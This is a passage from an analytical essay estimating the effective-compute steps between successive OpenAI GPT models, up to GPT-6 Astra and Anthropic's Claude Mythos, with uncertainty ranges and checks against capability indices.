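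Ord's argument is mainly about the future and is compatible with a large gain up to GPT-5. By his formula, the 1,000,000x increase that had already happened was equivalent to about 100x in pre-training. That is 10 times Epoch AI's estimate for o1, though a straight line through four orders of magnitude of mathematics scores is weak evidence for that figure.

Commenters on *How well does RL scale*, the version of Ord's essay that he posted for discussion, disputed several steps of the argument. One objected that reinforcement learning raises the limit on what a model can do, since a model without it may never solve some problems, however long it thinks. If so, comparing the slopes of the two graphs misses the main benefit of the training. Ord agreed that reinforcement learning makes longer thinking productive, but said his point was that developers then have to pay for the longer thinking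 every time someone uses the model.

The same commenter expected the next 1,000x of reinforcement learning to help at least as much as the last, by making even longer thinking worthwhile. The commenter also thought customers would pay more for models that could do longer tasks. Ord was sceptical that ordinary users would, since someone who pays about $1 a day for AI won't pay $1,000 a day for the equivalent of one more GPT generation.

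Another commenter, Jacob, questioned Ord's explanation for the shallow slope. Ord had pointed out that reinforcement learning gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pre-training does. But a constant disadvantage would shift the line without making it less steep, so reinforcement learning would have to become less efficient as training goes on to explain the slope.

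Longer answers could cause this. If the model only gets feedback at the end on whether its answer was right, a longer answer uses more compute without providing more feedback. While DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was training its R1 model, the answers grew steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. With steady growth like that, 100 times as much compute allows only 10 times as many training steps, which would make the slope half as steep. Developers could reduce this effect by limiting answer length.

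Jacob guessed that reinforcement learning needs 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude as pre-training, instead of Ord's 3. Matching a 100x increase in pre-training compute would then take 1,000x to 10,000x more reinforcement learning compute, which is still expensive but far less than the 1,000,000x implied by Ord's figure.

A third reply was that the two kinds of training teach different things. Reinforcement learning can teach skills that hardly appear in ordinary text, so developers may choose to use most of their compute on it even if it is less efficient on tasks that both can improve. In that case, there may be no meaningful way to convert compute used for one into an equivalent amount for the other.

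More systematic evidence is starting to appear. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study how performance grows with reinforcement learning, and fitted S-shaped curves to the results. Ord also assumes that his straight lines are the middle of an S-curve. Because an S-curve flattens out, extending the straight part over six orders of magnitude could give a badly wrong answer.

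Ord's exact ratio is therefore doubtful, but he is probably right that the reasoning gain up to GPT-5 took unusually little compute, because it came from scaling up from near zero. GPT-3 benefited from GPT-2's small budget in much the same way. A past 10x gain from reasoning is not a good reason to expect another 10x in every later generation.

### Three sizes for one step

These three calculations use the same 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the same 8-month halving time as in the earlier steps.

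| What counts | Calculation | Step | OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | (5 × 10²⁵) ÷ (2 × 10²⁵) | 2.5x | 0.4 |
| Also better pre-training methods | 2.5 × 2^(29/8) | about 30x | 1.5 |
| Also reasoning | 2.5 × 2^(29/8) × 10 | about 300x | 2.5 |

The multiplier for pre-training methods is 12x. The 5-to-14-month interval for the halving time gives multipliers from 4x to 56x, so the middle row could be from about 10x to 140x, even if the compute estimates are exactly right. The slower rates of 1.5x to 2x a year, based on Gundlach and colleagues' work, would make the middle row only 7x to 13x.

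If GPT-5 finished training two months before its release, the gap between the ends of training is 34 months, compared with 29 months between releases, because GPT-4 was released seven months after its training ended. With the 34-month gap, the second and third rows would be about 48x and 480x.

The last row may count some gains twice. The 8-month halving time comes from models' errors in predicting text up to 2023, so it can't include the reasoning methods of 2024, whereas rates based on benchmark scores can. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* listed reasoning as one reason Scher's rate might be too high. Scher replied that reasoning is another kind of algorithmic progress, like the switch to Transformers, though he acknowledged that longer thinking might make the comparison unfair.

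Either choice is fine as long as reasoning is counted only once. For example, the 6x-a-year estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives 76x over 29 months, and a total step of about 190x. That total already includes some of the gain from reasoning, so multiplying it by another 10x for reasoning would count that part twice and give 1,900x, which is much too high.

The compute estimates can introduce the same problem. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4o's training compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3, so some of the gains from GPT-4o's better methods may be counted as extra FLOP. If the estimate for GPT-5 relies on the one for GPT-4o, as in the rough check above, applying the full algorithmic multiplier would count those gains again.

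The 10x for reasoning includes longer thinking, which happens after training. Counting only the half that Epoch AI attributes to training would reduce the last row to about 100x.

All three rows leave out the gains from OpenAI's improvements to ordinary post-training between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The 10x covers only the difference between GPT-4o and o1, and no one has a reliable number for the earlier improvements.

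The middle row gives the fair comparison with earlier generations because, like the conventional estimates for those generations, it leaves out post-training. By that measure, the step to GPT-5 was about a tenth of the size of the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and a thirtieth of the size of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The last row includes post-training and puts the step to GPT-5 at 300x, which is about the same as the conventional estimate for GPT-2 to GPT-3 and smaller than the roughly 1,000x for GPT-3 to GPT-4. But GPT-4 also gained a lot from post-training, and adding even a 5x gain to the GPT-3 to GPT-4 step would raise it to about 5,000x.

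Splitting the step at GPT-4.5 makes the dependence on reasoning even clearer. GPT-4.5 had about 80x the effective compute of GPT-4, due to an 11x increase in raw compute and 23 months of better methods. GPT-5 came six months later and used less than a quarter of GPT-4.5's raw compute. Its effective compute was about 4 times GPT-4.5's if the gain from reasoning is included, but only about 0.4 times if it is excluded.

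## From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September, 13 months after GPT-5. Neither company has published a FLOP figure for its model. Judging by the hardware, Astra's pre-training probably took between 8 × 10²⁶ and 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 16 to 31 times the usual estimate for GPT-5. Better methods bring the effective-compute step to about 50–100x. But OpenAI released other models in between, and the step from the latest of those to Astra could be as small as 1.5x.

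### What OpenAI disclosed about Astra

The most useful number from OpenAI is how many GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic) it used to train Astra. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, OpenAI said that Astra came from its largest-ever training run, which used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said this was OpenAI's first training run on that many GPUs, but he declined to discuss the model's size or whether it was a new pre-train.

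Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told reporters that the company had used the more than 100,000 GPUs for pre-training, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经) in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026). Astra is therefore probably a new model rather than an older one with more post-training.

OpenAI didn't say which GPUs it used. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote on 6 September that OpenAI had trained Astra on "~100K+ NVIDIA Grace Blackwell NVLink72", as Soha's *CEO NVIDIA Jensen Huang chúc mừng OpenAI, nói AGI đã đến* reports. He must have meant 100,000 GPUs, or about 1,400 racks of 72. Soha took the figure to mean 100,000 complete systems, and PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) also wrote of 100,000 server racks, but that many racks would hold 7.2 million GPUs and draw 14 GW, at about 140 kW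 per rack. In the same post, Huang presented the 400,000 GPUs soon to come online as a big increase, which they wouldn't be if Astra had been trained on 7.2 million.

### From chips to FLOP

A Blackwell GPU can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, 2.5 times as many as the H100s that OpenAI probably used for GPT-4.5. If the run lasted 90 days and the chips spent 40% of their capacity on useful work, the total is:

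100,000 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Both the length of the run and the utilisation are assumptions. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) says training took 90 to 120 days, but gives no source. LifeArchitect's page *GPT 6* says training began around January 2026 and pre-training ended around July, also without a source. That is about 180 days, though OpenAI may not have had all 100,000 GPUs running from the start.

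The precision of the arithmetic matters as much as the duration because, as with GPT-4.5, training in 8-bit instead of 16-bit could double the total. One outside analyst of AI hardware thinks that leading developers now pre-train mostly in 8-bit. His main evidence is that Nvidia's next generation of chips speeds up 8-bit arithmetic far more than 16-bit, which suggests that Nvidia's customers want it. This is a reasonable inference about the industry, but it doesn't show which precision OpenAI used for Astra.

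This table gives the calculated total for each combination, with 100,000 GPUs at 40% utilisation.

| Length of run | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 5.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁷ |
| 90 days | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 120 days | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 2.1 × 10²⁷ |
| 180 days | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 3.1 × 10²⁷ |

If utilisation also varies from 30% to 50%, the range widens to 3.9 × 10²⁶–3.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The 90-day row is a reasonable central estimate.

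The highest compute estimates may be hard to reconcile with the amount of text available. The same analyst estimates that a mixture-of-experts model of this kind should be trained on about 120 tokens per active parameter, and that developers have at most about 200 trillion unique tokens. Training compute is roughly 6 × active parameters × tokens, so a run of 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP would suit a model with about 1 trillion active parameters and 125 trillion tokens. A run of 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 250 trillion tokens, so OpenAI would have had to repeat some data or build a larger model than this ratio implies, both of which are possible.

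The claim that Astra used more compute than GPT-4.5 is much safer. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably do so. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit precision, Astra's cluster could perform 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the middle estimate for GPT-4.5, in about 25 days.

The increase over GPT-4.5 seems to come mostly from better chips. A 90-day run on 100,000 GPUs takes 216 million chip-hours, only 17% more than the estimated 185 million for GPT-4.5. It would still have cost more because Blackwell chips are more expensive to rent. Infobae uses $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour, which puts a run of 90 to 120 days at about $500 million to $1 billion.

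All of these figures leave out reinforcement learning. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't say how OpenAI divided compute among them. If reinforcement learning took as much compute as pre-training, the total would double. OpenAI also told reporters that, for the first time, other models had played a significant part in supervising the training. It isn't obvious whether the compute used to run those models belongs in Astra's total.

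### Two guesses about Claude Mythos

Anthropic hasn't published a chip count for Mythos, so outsiders have to base compute estimates on how much hardware the company could have had. In April 2026, just before the announcement, an AI safety researcher guessed that training Mythos had taken around 10²⁷ FLOP. After more thought, he lowered the guess to perhaps 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

His lower figure starts from a data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic, which had about 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips in November 2025. Running flat out in 8-bit, they could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP a month. He assumed that Anthropic used a third of the chips for three months at 30% utilisation:

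(1.7 × 10²⁷) × 3 months × ⅓ × 0.3 ≈ 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The analyst who expects 8-bit training based his estimate on electric power instead. He thinks each of the leading AI companies had 1 to 2 GW of computing capacity in late 2025 and could use about 300 MW of it for one training run. That is enough to power 300,000 Trainium 2 chips or 200,000 H100s, and either set of chips can perform about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second in 8-bit. Three months at 40% utilisation gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

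The two estimates use nearly the same method. They differ because the second assumes 1.8 times as many chips and 1.3 times the utilisation. No one outside Anthropic knows the actual chip count or utilisation, so the agreement to within a factor of three mainly shows that both people had a similar idea of how much hardware was available.

Prices give a rough check on these guesses. Anthropic charges twice as much for input to Mythos 5, a later version, as for Opus 4.6. If price rises with the square root of compute, as in Aschenbrenner's price argument, twice the price suggests about 4 times the compute. A speculative estimate for Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would put Mythos at 6 × 10²⁶. That is closer to the lower guess, but part of the price difference could come from a higher profit margin rather than a larger model.

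There are no better estimates than these. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists ten analyses from 16 September to 18 November 2026, and none is about the training compute of Mythos or Astra. Epoch AI has also projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, but it counts only models whose compute it can estimate, so some of the largest models can drop out of such counts as developers publish less.

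### The steps from GPT-4 and GPT-5

These calculations use Astra's 90-day figures, with 16-bit arithmetic for the low end and 8-bit for the high end. The multiplier for methods is again based on an 8-month halving time.

| Measured from | Months | Raw compute | Methods | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42 | 39x to 78x | 38x | 1,500x to 3,000x |
| GPT-4.5 | 18 | 3.5x to 7x | 4.8x | 17x to 34x |
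| GPT-5 | 13 | 16x to 31x | 3.1x | 50x to 100x |

The step from GPT-5 is 1.7 to 2.0 OOMs, and the step from GPT-4 is 3.2 to 3.5 OOMs. Using the 5-to-14-month interval for the halving time widens the ranges to 30x to 190x for the step from GPT-5 and 300x to 26,000x for the step from GPT-4. The slower rates of 1.5x to 2x a year would put the step from GPT-4 at only about 160x to 880x.

None of these steps includes the gain from reasoning, which is roughly 10x. Including it would raise the step from GPT-4 to between 15,000x and 30,000x. It doesn't apply to the step from GPT-5, which was already a reasoning model.

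Astra's raw compute is close to the 10²⁷ FLOP that Transformer estimated GPT-5 would need to continue OpenAI's earlier pattern. The increase of 39x to 78x over GPT-4 is similar to the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but it took 42 months instead of 33. By the old convention of 100x per version number, a model called GPT-6 would have used 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, at least 100 times as much as Astra probably did. By the shorthand of 500x effective compute per generation, GPT-6 would have 250,000 times GPT-4's effective compute.

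The estimates may also attribute too much of the gain to the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and too little to the step from GPT-5 to Astra. The hardware analyst suspects that OpenAI built GPT-5 on the same pre-trained network as GPT-4o, which it had released in May 2024. If so, GPT-5's pre-training methods were already more than a year old when it came out, and Astra's were 28 months ahead of them instead of 13. That would raise the multiplier for pre-training methods to 11x and the step from GPT-5 to Astra to between 180x and 350x. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would fall from 30x to about 8x, so the total from GPT-4 to Astra wouldn't change.

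### Which model came before Astra?

GPT-5 was the last whole-numbered model before GPT-6, but OpenAI had released several newer models by September 2026. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 by late April, and METR had tested GPT-5.6 Sol by June.

Little is known about GPT-5.5's training. According to CalcSnippets, a weak secondhand source, OpenAI said on 29 April that it had trained GPT-5.5 at its site in Abilene, Texas, which it also used for Astra. If Brockman is right that Astra was the first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, GPT-5.5 used no more than that.

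The hardware analyst guessed that "Spud", apparently OpenAI's internal name for GPT-5.5, had taken about 10²⁷ FLOP. He later suggested 1.3 × 10²⁷ for either GPT-5.5 or the same base model after further training for GPT-5.6. He based that figure on the same estimate of chip supply he used for Mythos. It is within Brockman's limit, since about 80,000 Blackwell GPUs can do the work of 200,000 H100s.

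The guess for GPT-5.5 assumes 8-bit training, so it should be compared with Astra's 8-bit figure of 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. (Astra's 16-bit figure would make it smaller than GPT-5.5, but OpenAI said Astra was its largest run.) Astra would then have 1.6x the raw compute of GPT-5.5. Four months of better methods add a factor of 1.4, for a step of about 2x. If GPT-5.6 Sol used 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, Astra would have only 1.2x Sol's raw compute, and the step from Sol to Astra would be about 1.5x.

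GPT-5.5 could also have been much smaller. If OpenAI trained it on no more compute than GPT-5, the step from GPT-5.5 to Astra would be 22x to 44x. The available evidence is consistent with either a routine update or an increase of more than 1.5 OOMs.

Astra's pre-training used only 1.7 to 3.4 times as much compute as xAI's Grok 3, which had used an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year and a half earlier.

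Anthropic's models raise the same problem. The two guesses for Mythos imply that it used about 15 to 38 times the compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released 14 months earlier, but only 3 to 9 times the speculative figure for Opus 4. The price check on Mythos assumes that Opus 4.6, released about two months before Mythos was announced, has the same base model as Opus 4. If so, comparing Mythos with Opus 4.6 instead of Opus 4, which was almost a year old, would barely change the compute ratio but would lower the multiplier based on release dates from 2.6x to 1.2x.

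### Aschenbrenner's projection so far

In 2024 Aschenbrenner projected that effective compute would grow by 3 to 6 OOMs between GPT-4 and the end of 2027. He expected training compute and algorithmic efficiency to each contribute about half an OOM a year, and any gains from unhobbling would be additional.

Astra came out three and a half years after GPT-4. At half an OOM a year, training compute would have grown by 1.75 OOMs, or 56x, to about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is within the range of 8 × 10²⁶ to 1.6 × 10²⁷ for Astra. GPT-4.5 was also close to the projection, with an estimated 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP against a projected 1.9 × 10²⁶. GPT-5 used only about a seventh of the projected compute. So far, OpenAI's largest training runs have kept pace with the projection, but its flagship models haven't always.

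The algorithmic half of the projection is much harder to check. Adding the 38x for better methods brings the total to 3.2 to 3.5 OOMs, just inside Aschenbrenner's range and close to the 3.5 that his yearly rates imply. But the 38x comes from the 8-month halving time, which is nearly the rate he assumed, so the agreement is almost no evidence about progress in methods. With the slower rates, growth from GPT-4 to Astra is 2.2 to 2.9 OOMs, still below his range.

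His forecast for hardware was more ambitious. He expected the largest training clusters to reach the equivalent of about a million H100s, drawing 1 GW, in 2026. Astra's 100,000 GPUs are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s. The 400,000 GPUs that Huang says are coming soon would be equivalent to a million H100s, and Infobae estimates that they would draw about 1.2 GW. Huang gave no date for training a model on them.

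A 90-day run on all 400,000 at 40% utilisation would take 3.1 × 10²⁷ to 6.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or about 160 to 310 times GPT-4's compute. If OpenAI released the model at the end of 2027, 57 months of better methods would multiply that by about 140, for a total of 4.3 to 4.6 OOMs over GPT-4. The slower rates would give 3.0 to 3.9. Reaching 6 OOMs would take an increase of more than 300x over Astra in about 16 months. That is several times the estimated step from GPT-5 to Astra, which took slightly less time.

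## How uncertain each estimated step is

Most of the estimated steps could be wrong by a factor of three to five in either direction, and including post-training can change a step by even more. Scores on capability tests broadly agree with the estimates, but a prediction based only on release dates would have matched those scores almost as well.

### Combining the errors

If the compute ratio and the algorithmic multiplier are both twice too high, the step is four times too high, an error of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 OOMs. That is the worst case, though. Independent errors are as likely to offset each other as to pile up, so the usual rule is to combine them "in quadrature", by adding their squares and taking the square root:

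total error = √(compute error² + multiplier error²)

For GPT-3 to GPT-4, the compute ratio ranges from 27x to 133x, or about 0.35 OOMs either way. The multiplier ranges from 5x to 97x, or about 0.64 OOMs either way. The combined uncertainty is √(0.35² + 0.64²) ≈ 0.7 OOMs, a factor of a little over five. The central estimate is 1,160x, so the step could be roughly 200x to 6,000x. Multiplying the extremes gave 140x to 13,000x, but the step would reach those values only if both figures were at the same end of their ranges.

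Because the errors are squared before they are added, the larger one dominates. If OpenAI published GPT-4's exact training compute, the range would only narrow to about 270x to 5,000x, because most of the uncertainty is about methods. The 5-to-14-month interval for the halving time adds about 0.23 OOMs of error for each year between two models. For models more than about 18 months apart, this error is larger than the uncertainty about GPT-4's compute.

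Independence is a fair assumption when the compute figure comes from counting chips, but not when it comes from benchmark scores, because efficient methods make a model look as if it used more FLOP. When Epoch AI tested the benchmark approach on DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times the model's true compute.

### The range for each step

This table applies the same calculation to every step, leaving out post-training. The results are new calculations, not published estimates. Where both models' compute is uncertain, the range includes both errors. For GPT-5, Epoch AI gives only a probable upper limit, twice its median estimate, so the calculation assumes a lower limit of half the median.

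| Step | Central value | Range | Largest source of error | Evidence on compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 300x | 95x to 950x | How long GPT-2 trained | Published designs, but a guess for the length of GPT-2's run |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 1,160x | 200x to 6,000x | Yearly rate of better methods | Published design for GPT-3, leaked hardware figures for GPT-4 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 80x | 18x to 370x | Yearly rate of better methods | Leaked hardware figures for GPT-4, outside estimate of GPT-4.5's hardware |
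| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 30x | 6x to 160x | Yearly rate of better methods | Outside guess for GPT-5 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 70x | 16x to 300x | Length and precision of Astra's run | OpenAI's chip count for Astra, outside guesses for the rest |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra | None | 2x to 44x | GPT-5.5's compute | Outside guess |

The halving time has a 95% confidence interval, but the compute ranges are mostly judgements about what is plausible, so the ranges for each step aren't exact probabilities. They also spread the error evenly on both sides, which is a simplification. This matters most for the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, because the usual figure for GPT-2's compute is near the high end of the plausible values. Calculating the two sides separately gives a range of 140x to 1,400x for that step.

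Some comparisons between steps are fairly safe even though the ranges overlap. The steps to GPT-4 and GPT-5 took similar lengths of time, so an error in the yearly rate would change both by nearly the same factor. On the central figures, the step to GPT-4 was about 38 times as large as the step to GPT-5. Uncertainty about compute widens that to between 6 and 220 times.

### Choices outside the ranges

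The interval for the halving time reflects uncertainty about the field's average rate of progress, but not how far one pair of models can depart from that average. If GPT-3 was a simple scale-up of GPT-2, as Aschenbrenner argues, the step was 75x, which is below the entire range in the table.

A rate for Transformers alone would suit the GPT steps better, but the data are too sparse to estimate one reliably. When Ho and colleagues estimated the halving time for models other than Transformers, the central estimate was 8.8 months, close to their main estimate, but the interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time means that methods got worse. Ho and colleagues also warn that researchers may have moved to more favourable test settings over time, which would make progress look faster than it was, and more data of the same kind wouldn't correct this.

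Pooling the ten best equations gives an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months for the halving time, but the extremes mean little for a single pair of models. Over the 33 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4, a 1.5-month halving time would give a multiplier of four million, which is an implausibly large improvement in OpenAI's methods.

Whether to count gains from post-training is a matter of definition. Counting the gain from reasoning raises the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 from 30x to 300x, a difference of 1 OOM, which is larger than the combined error of about 0.7 OOM. Averaging the two to get about 95x would be a mistake, because that number would be wrong under both definitions.

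### Errors in the total

GPT-3's compute cancels out of the total from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If GPT-3 used twice as much compute as estimated, the first step would double, the second would halve, and their product would stay the same. How advanced GPT-3's methods were doesn't affect the total either. If they were behind the trend, some of the gain moves from the first step to the second.

This cancellation is more useful for later models, because GPT-5's compute is much less certain than GPT-3's. If GPT-5 used 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 5 × 10²⁵, the step from GPT-4 would be 60x instead of 30x and the step to Astra would be 35x instead of 70x. The total from GPT-4 to Astra would still be about 2,100x.

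An error in the yearly rate accumulates instead, because it shifts every step in the same direction. Suppose efficiency really doubled every 12 months instead of every 8. Over the 49 months from GPT-2 to GPT-4, the efficiency multiplier would be 17x instead of 70x, so the estimated total would be four times too high. By the release of Astra, 91 months after GPT-2, it would be 14 times too high.

For the same reason, the multiplier errors in the two early steps have to be added directly, which gives 0.31 + 0.64 = 0.95 OOMs. The total from GPT-2 to GPT-4 is about 350,000x, with a range of roughly 30,000x to 4,000,000x after including the uncertainty about both models' compute.

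### Measuring capability instead

These estimates concern what developers put into their models, and can be partly checked against how much the models improved. A single benchmark is not enough for this, because old models score close to zero on hard tests and new ones score close to 100% on easy tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining dozens of benchmarks of different difficulty into one score. It grew out of the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

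The index assumes that a model's result on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two equally difficult benchmarks with different values of α. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index would go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

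Epoch AI fits all three quantities at once, using only benchmark results. The index is useful as a check because the fit involves no assumptions about a model's compute or release date.

The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between models are meaningful. Scores can shift slightly when new results come in, and Epoch AI warns that developers can inflate them by optimising for particular benchmarks.

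### From index points to effective compute

Comparing the index with the estimated steps requires a conversion rate. The Rosetta Stone paper by Ho and colleagues provides one with k, its measure of the value of extra compute, which averages 0.168 across three families of Llama models. On the paper's original scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a gap that corresponds to 20 points on the index. Ten times the compute is therefore worth:

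0.168 × ln(10) × 20 ÷ (2.65 − 1.81) ≈ 9.2 points

The separate Llama families give values from 6.6 to 11 points, which produce the ranges in the next table. The first three models' scores come from Epoch AI's September 2026 table, which lists GPT-4 at 126.2 and GPT-4.5 at 137.6. Epoch AI reported 166 for Astra the same month.

| Step | Gain on the index | Step implied by the gain | Estimate from compute and methods |
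|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 11 points | 17x (11x to 55x) | 80x |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 24 points | 380x (150x to 4,200x) | 30x, or 300x with reasoning |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 16 points | 55x (29x to 270x) | 70x |

The last two rows agree quite well if the step to GPT-5 includes reasoning. It should include reasoning, because better reasoning raises benchmark scores however one classifies it. Benchmark scores also reflect gains from ordinary post-training that the estimates leave out.

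The index can also narrow the step from GPT-5.5 to Astra, which could be anywhere from 2x to 44x based on the compute evidence. GPT-5.5 scores 158.7, about 7 points below Astra, which implies a step of roughly 6x.

The earliest steps can't be checked this way, because the table starts with models from February 2023. The closest available comparison is with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a later version of GPT-3.5, which scored 113 in June 2023 and 118 that November. GPT-4's lead of 8 to 13 points over it implies a step of 7x to 27x, similar to Redwood Research's estimate of 10x to 30x for GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

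The conversion is rough, partly because GPT-4's score is uncertain. Its 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, a width equivalent to one OOM. OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 4 points lower than the March version used here.

The slope is even less certain. Meta trained the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on the same amount of text, so the larger one used 10 times as much compute. It scores 15 points higher in the September 2026 table. At 15 points per OOM, the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would imply a step of only about 37x, and reasoning would not be needed to explain the gain.

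### Two lines that both go up

Even a close match would be weak confirmation, because effective compute and the index both rise with time. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, the score would have risen 15 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to Astra, and it actually rose 16. The trend and the two release dates were therefore enough to predict the gain closely, without knowing how many chips OpenAI had used.

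Models whose compute didn't increase with release date provide better tests. GPT-5 was newer than GPT-4.5 but probably used much less compute. The estimated step between them is about 4x with reasoning included and 0.4x without it, but GPT-5 scored 12 points higher, which implies a step of about 22x.

The estimates for GPT-4 to GPT-5 look better than this because two errors offset each other. Compared with the index, the step to GPT-4.5 is about five times too large and the step from there to GPT-5 is about five times too small. OpenAI may have gained less from new methods in GPT-4.5 than the average rate suggests, and the 10x for reasoning may be too low for GPT-5. GPT-5 may also have used more compute than Epoch AI thinks.

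Llama 3.1 405B also fits the prediction poorly. It came out 16 months after GPT-4 and used about 1.8 times as much compute, so an 8-month halving time predicts an effective-compute step of about 7x and a gain of 8 points. The actual gain was less than 3 points. Meta's methods may have been less efficient than OpenAI's, and a single yearly rate ignores such differences between developers.

### Predicting GPT-4.5

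*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* tests whether GPT-4.5 performed as well as its compute would suggest. It uses eight text-only Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months, which left little time for methods to improve, so differences in the models' performance should mostly reflect compute. The essay fits a relationship between the models' pre-training compute and their benchmark scores, then extends it to a model with 10 times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5's scores match or exceed the scores this relationship predicts.

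This was useful evidence against the view, common after GPT-4.5's lukewarm reception, that pre-training had stopped working. It is much weaker evidence about the size of the step. The tenfold increase was an input to the prediction, so the test can't confirm it independently. If GPT-4.5 had used 5 times GPT-4's compute with better methods, it could have performed just as well. The prediction also extrapolates well beyond the data. The essay's figure of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 implies 2.5 × 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5, more than six times the compute of the largest Llama model.

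The essay also starts from GPT-4's own performance, adds efficiency gains of 4x a year, and reports very similar results. Over two years, that amounts to a step of about 160x. A step of that size should add about 20 points on the index, but GPT-4.5 gained only 11. The two analyses use different sets of benchmarks, which may explain some of the gap. One commenter on the essay pointed out that post-training has become more effective and perhaps more focused on the tests themselves, so it is hard to isolate the effect of pre-training without access to the models before post-training.

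Testing Epoch AI's lower compute figure for GPT-4.5 this way would be even less informative, because that figure seems to come from benchmark scores.

### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

In its testing report for Mythos Preview, Anthropic used its own version of the index to check whether its models' pace of improvement had changed. This version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Anthropic fitted one straight line to its earlier models and another to its later ones. The second line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the first, depending on which model marked the change.

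*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* traces that spread to the choice of which model starts the change. If the change starts at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it starts at Opus 4.6, the pace rises from 15.7 to 67.4. But the 67.4 figure depends on just two models announced two months apart, and it would have been about a third lower if Anthropic had announced Mythos a month later.

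The essay's estimate of the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, based on scores read off Anthropic's chart, is about 8 points, or six months of progress at the old pace. The "over eight months" in its title comes from the steepest slope. Anthropic later fitted the data and found Mythos 5.8 points above the earlier trend, or about five months ahead. For cybersecurity alone, Epoch AI found Mythos around seven months ahead.

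If Anthropic's points are worth about as much as Epoch AI's, 8 points imply a step of 7x. The outside guesses at Mythos's compute, combined with two months of better methods, give about 4x to 10x. The two estimates agree well for such speculative inputs, but this doesn't show that the compute guesses are right, because better methods and a larger training run would look the same on the index. Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to human research and doesn't disclose the details.

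The jump might also be partly noise. Few benchmarks are difficult enough to measure Mythos precisely, and Anthropic says that a different reasonable set of benchmarks could raise or lower the model's score. Ho and colleagues tested a similar two-line method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, and the method detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

Anthropic announced its next model, Opus 4.7, nine days after Mythos, and Opus 4.7 was back on the old trend. The essay's author thinks Mythos was probably an outlier, perhaps because Anthropic used more compute to train it than is usual for its models.

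## What cap sizes the history suggests

With a cap of 10x per model, OpenAI would have needed about three models for each of the steps to GPT-3 and GPT-4. A 100x cap would have required two models per step, and a 2x cap nine or ten. The slowdown from any of these caps would have depended as much on the waiting time between models as on the size of the cap.

### Counting the models

To find how many models a developer needs to cover a step S under a cap c, divide the logarithms and round up:

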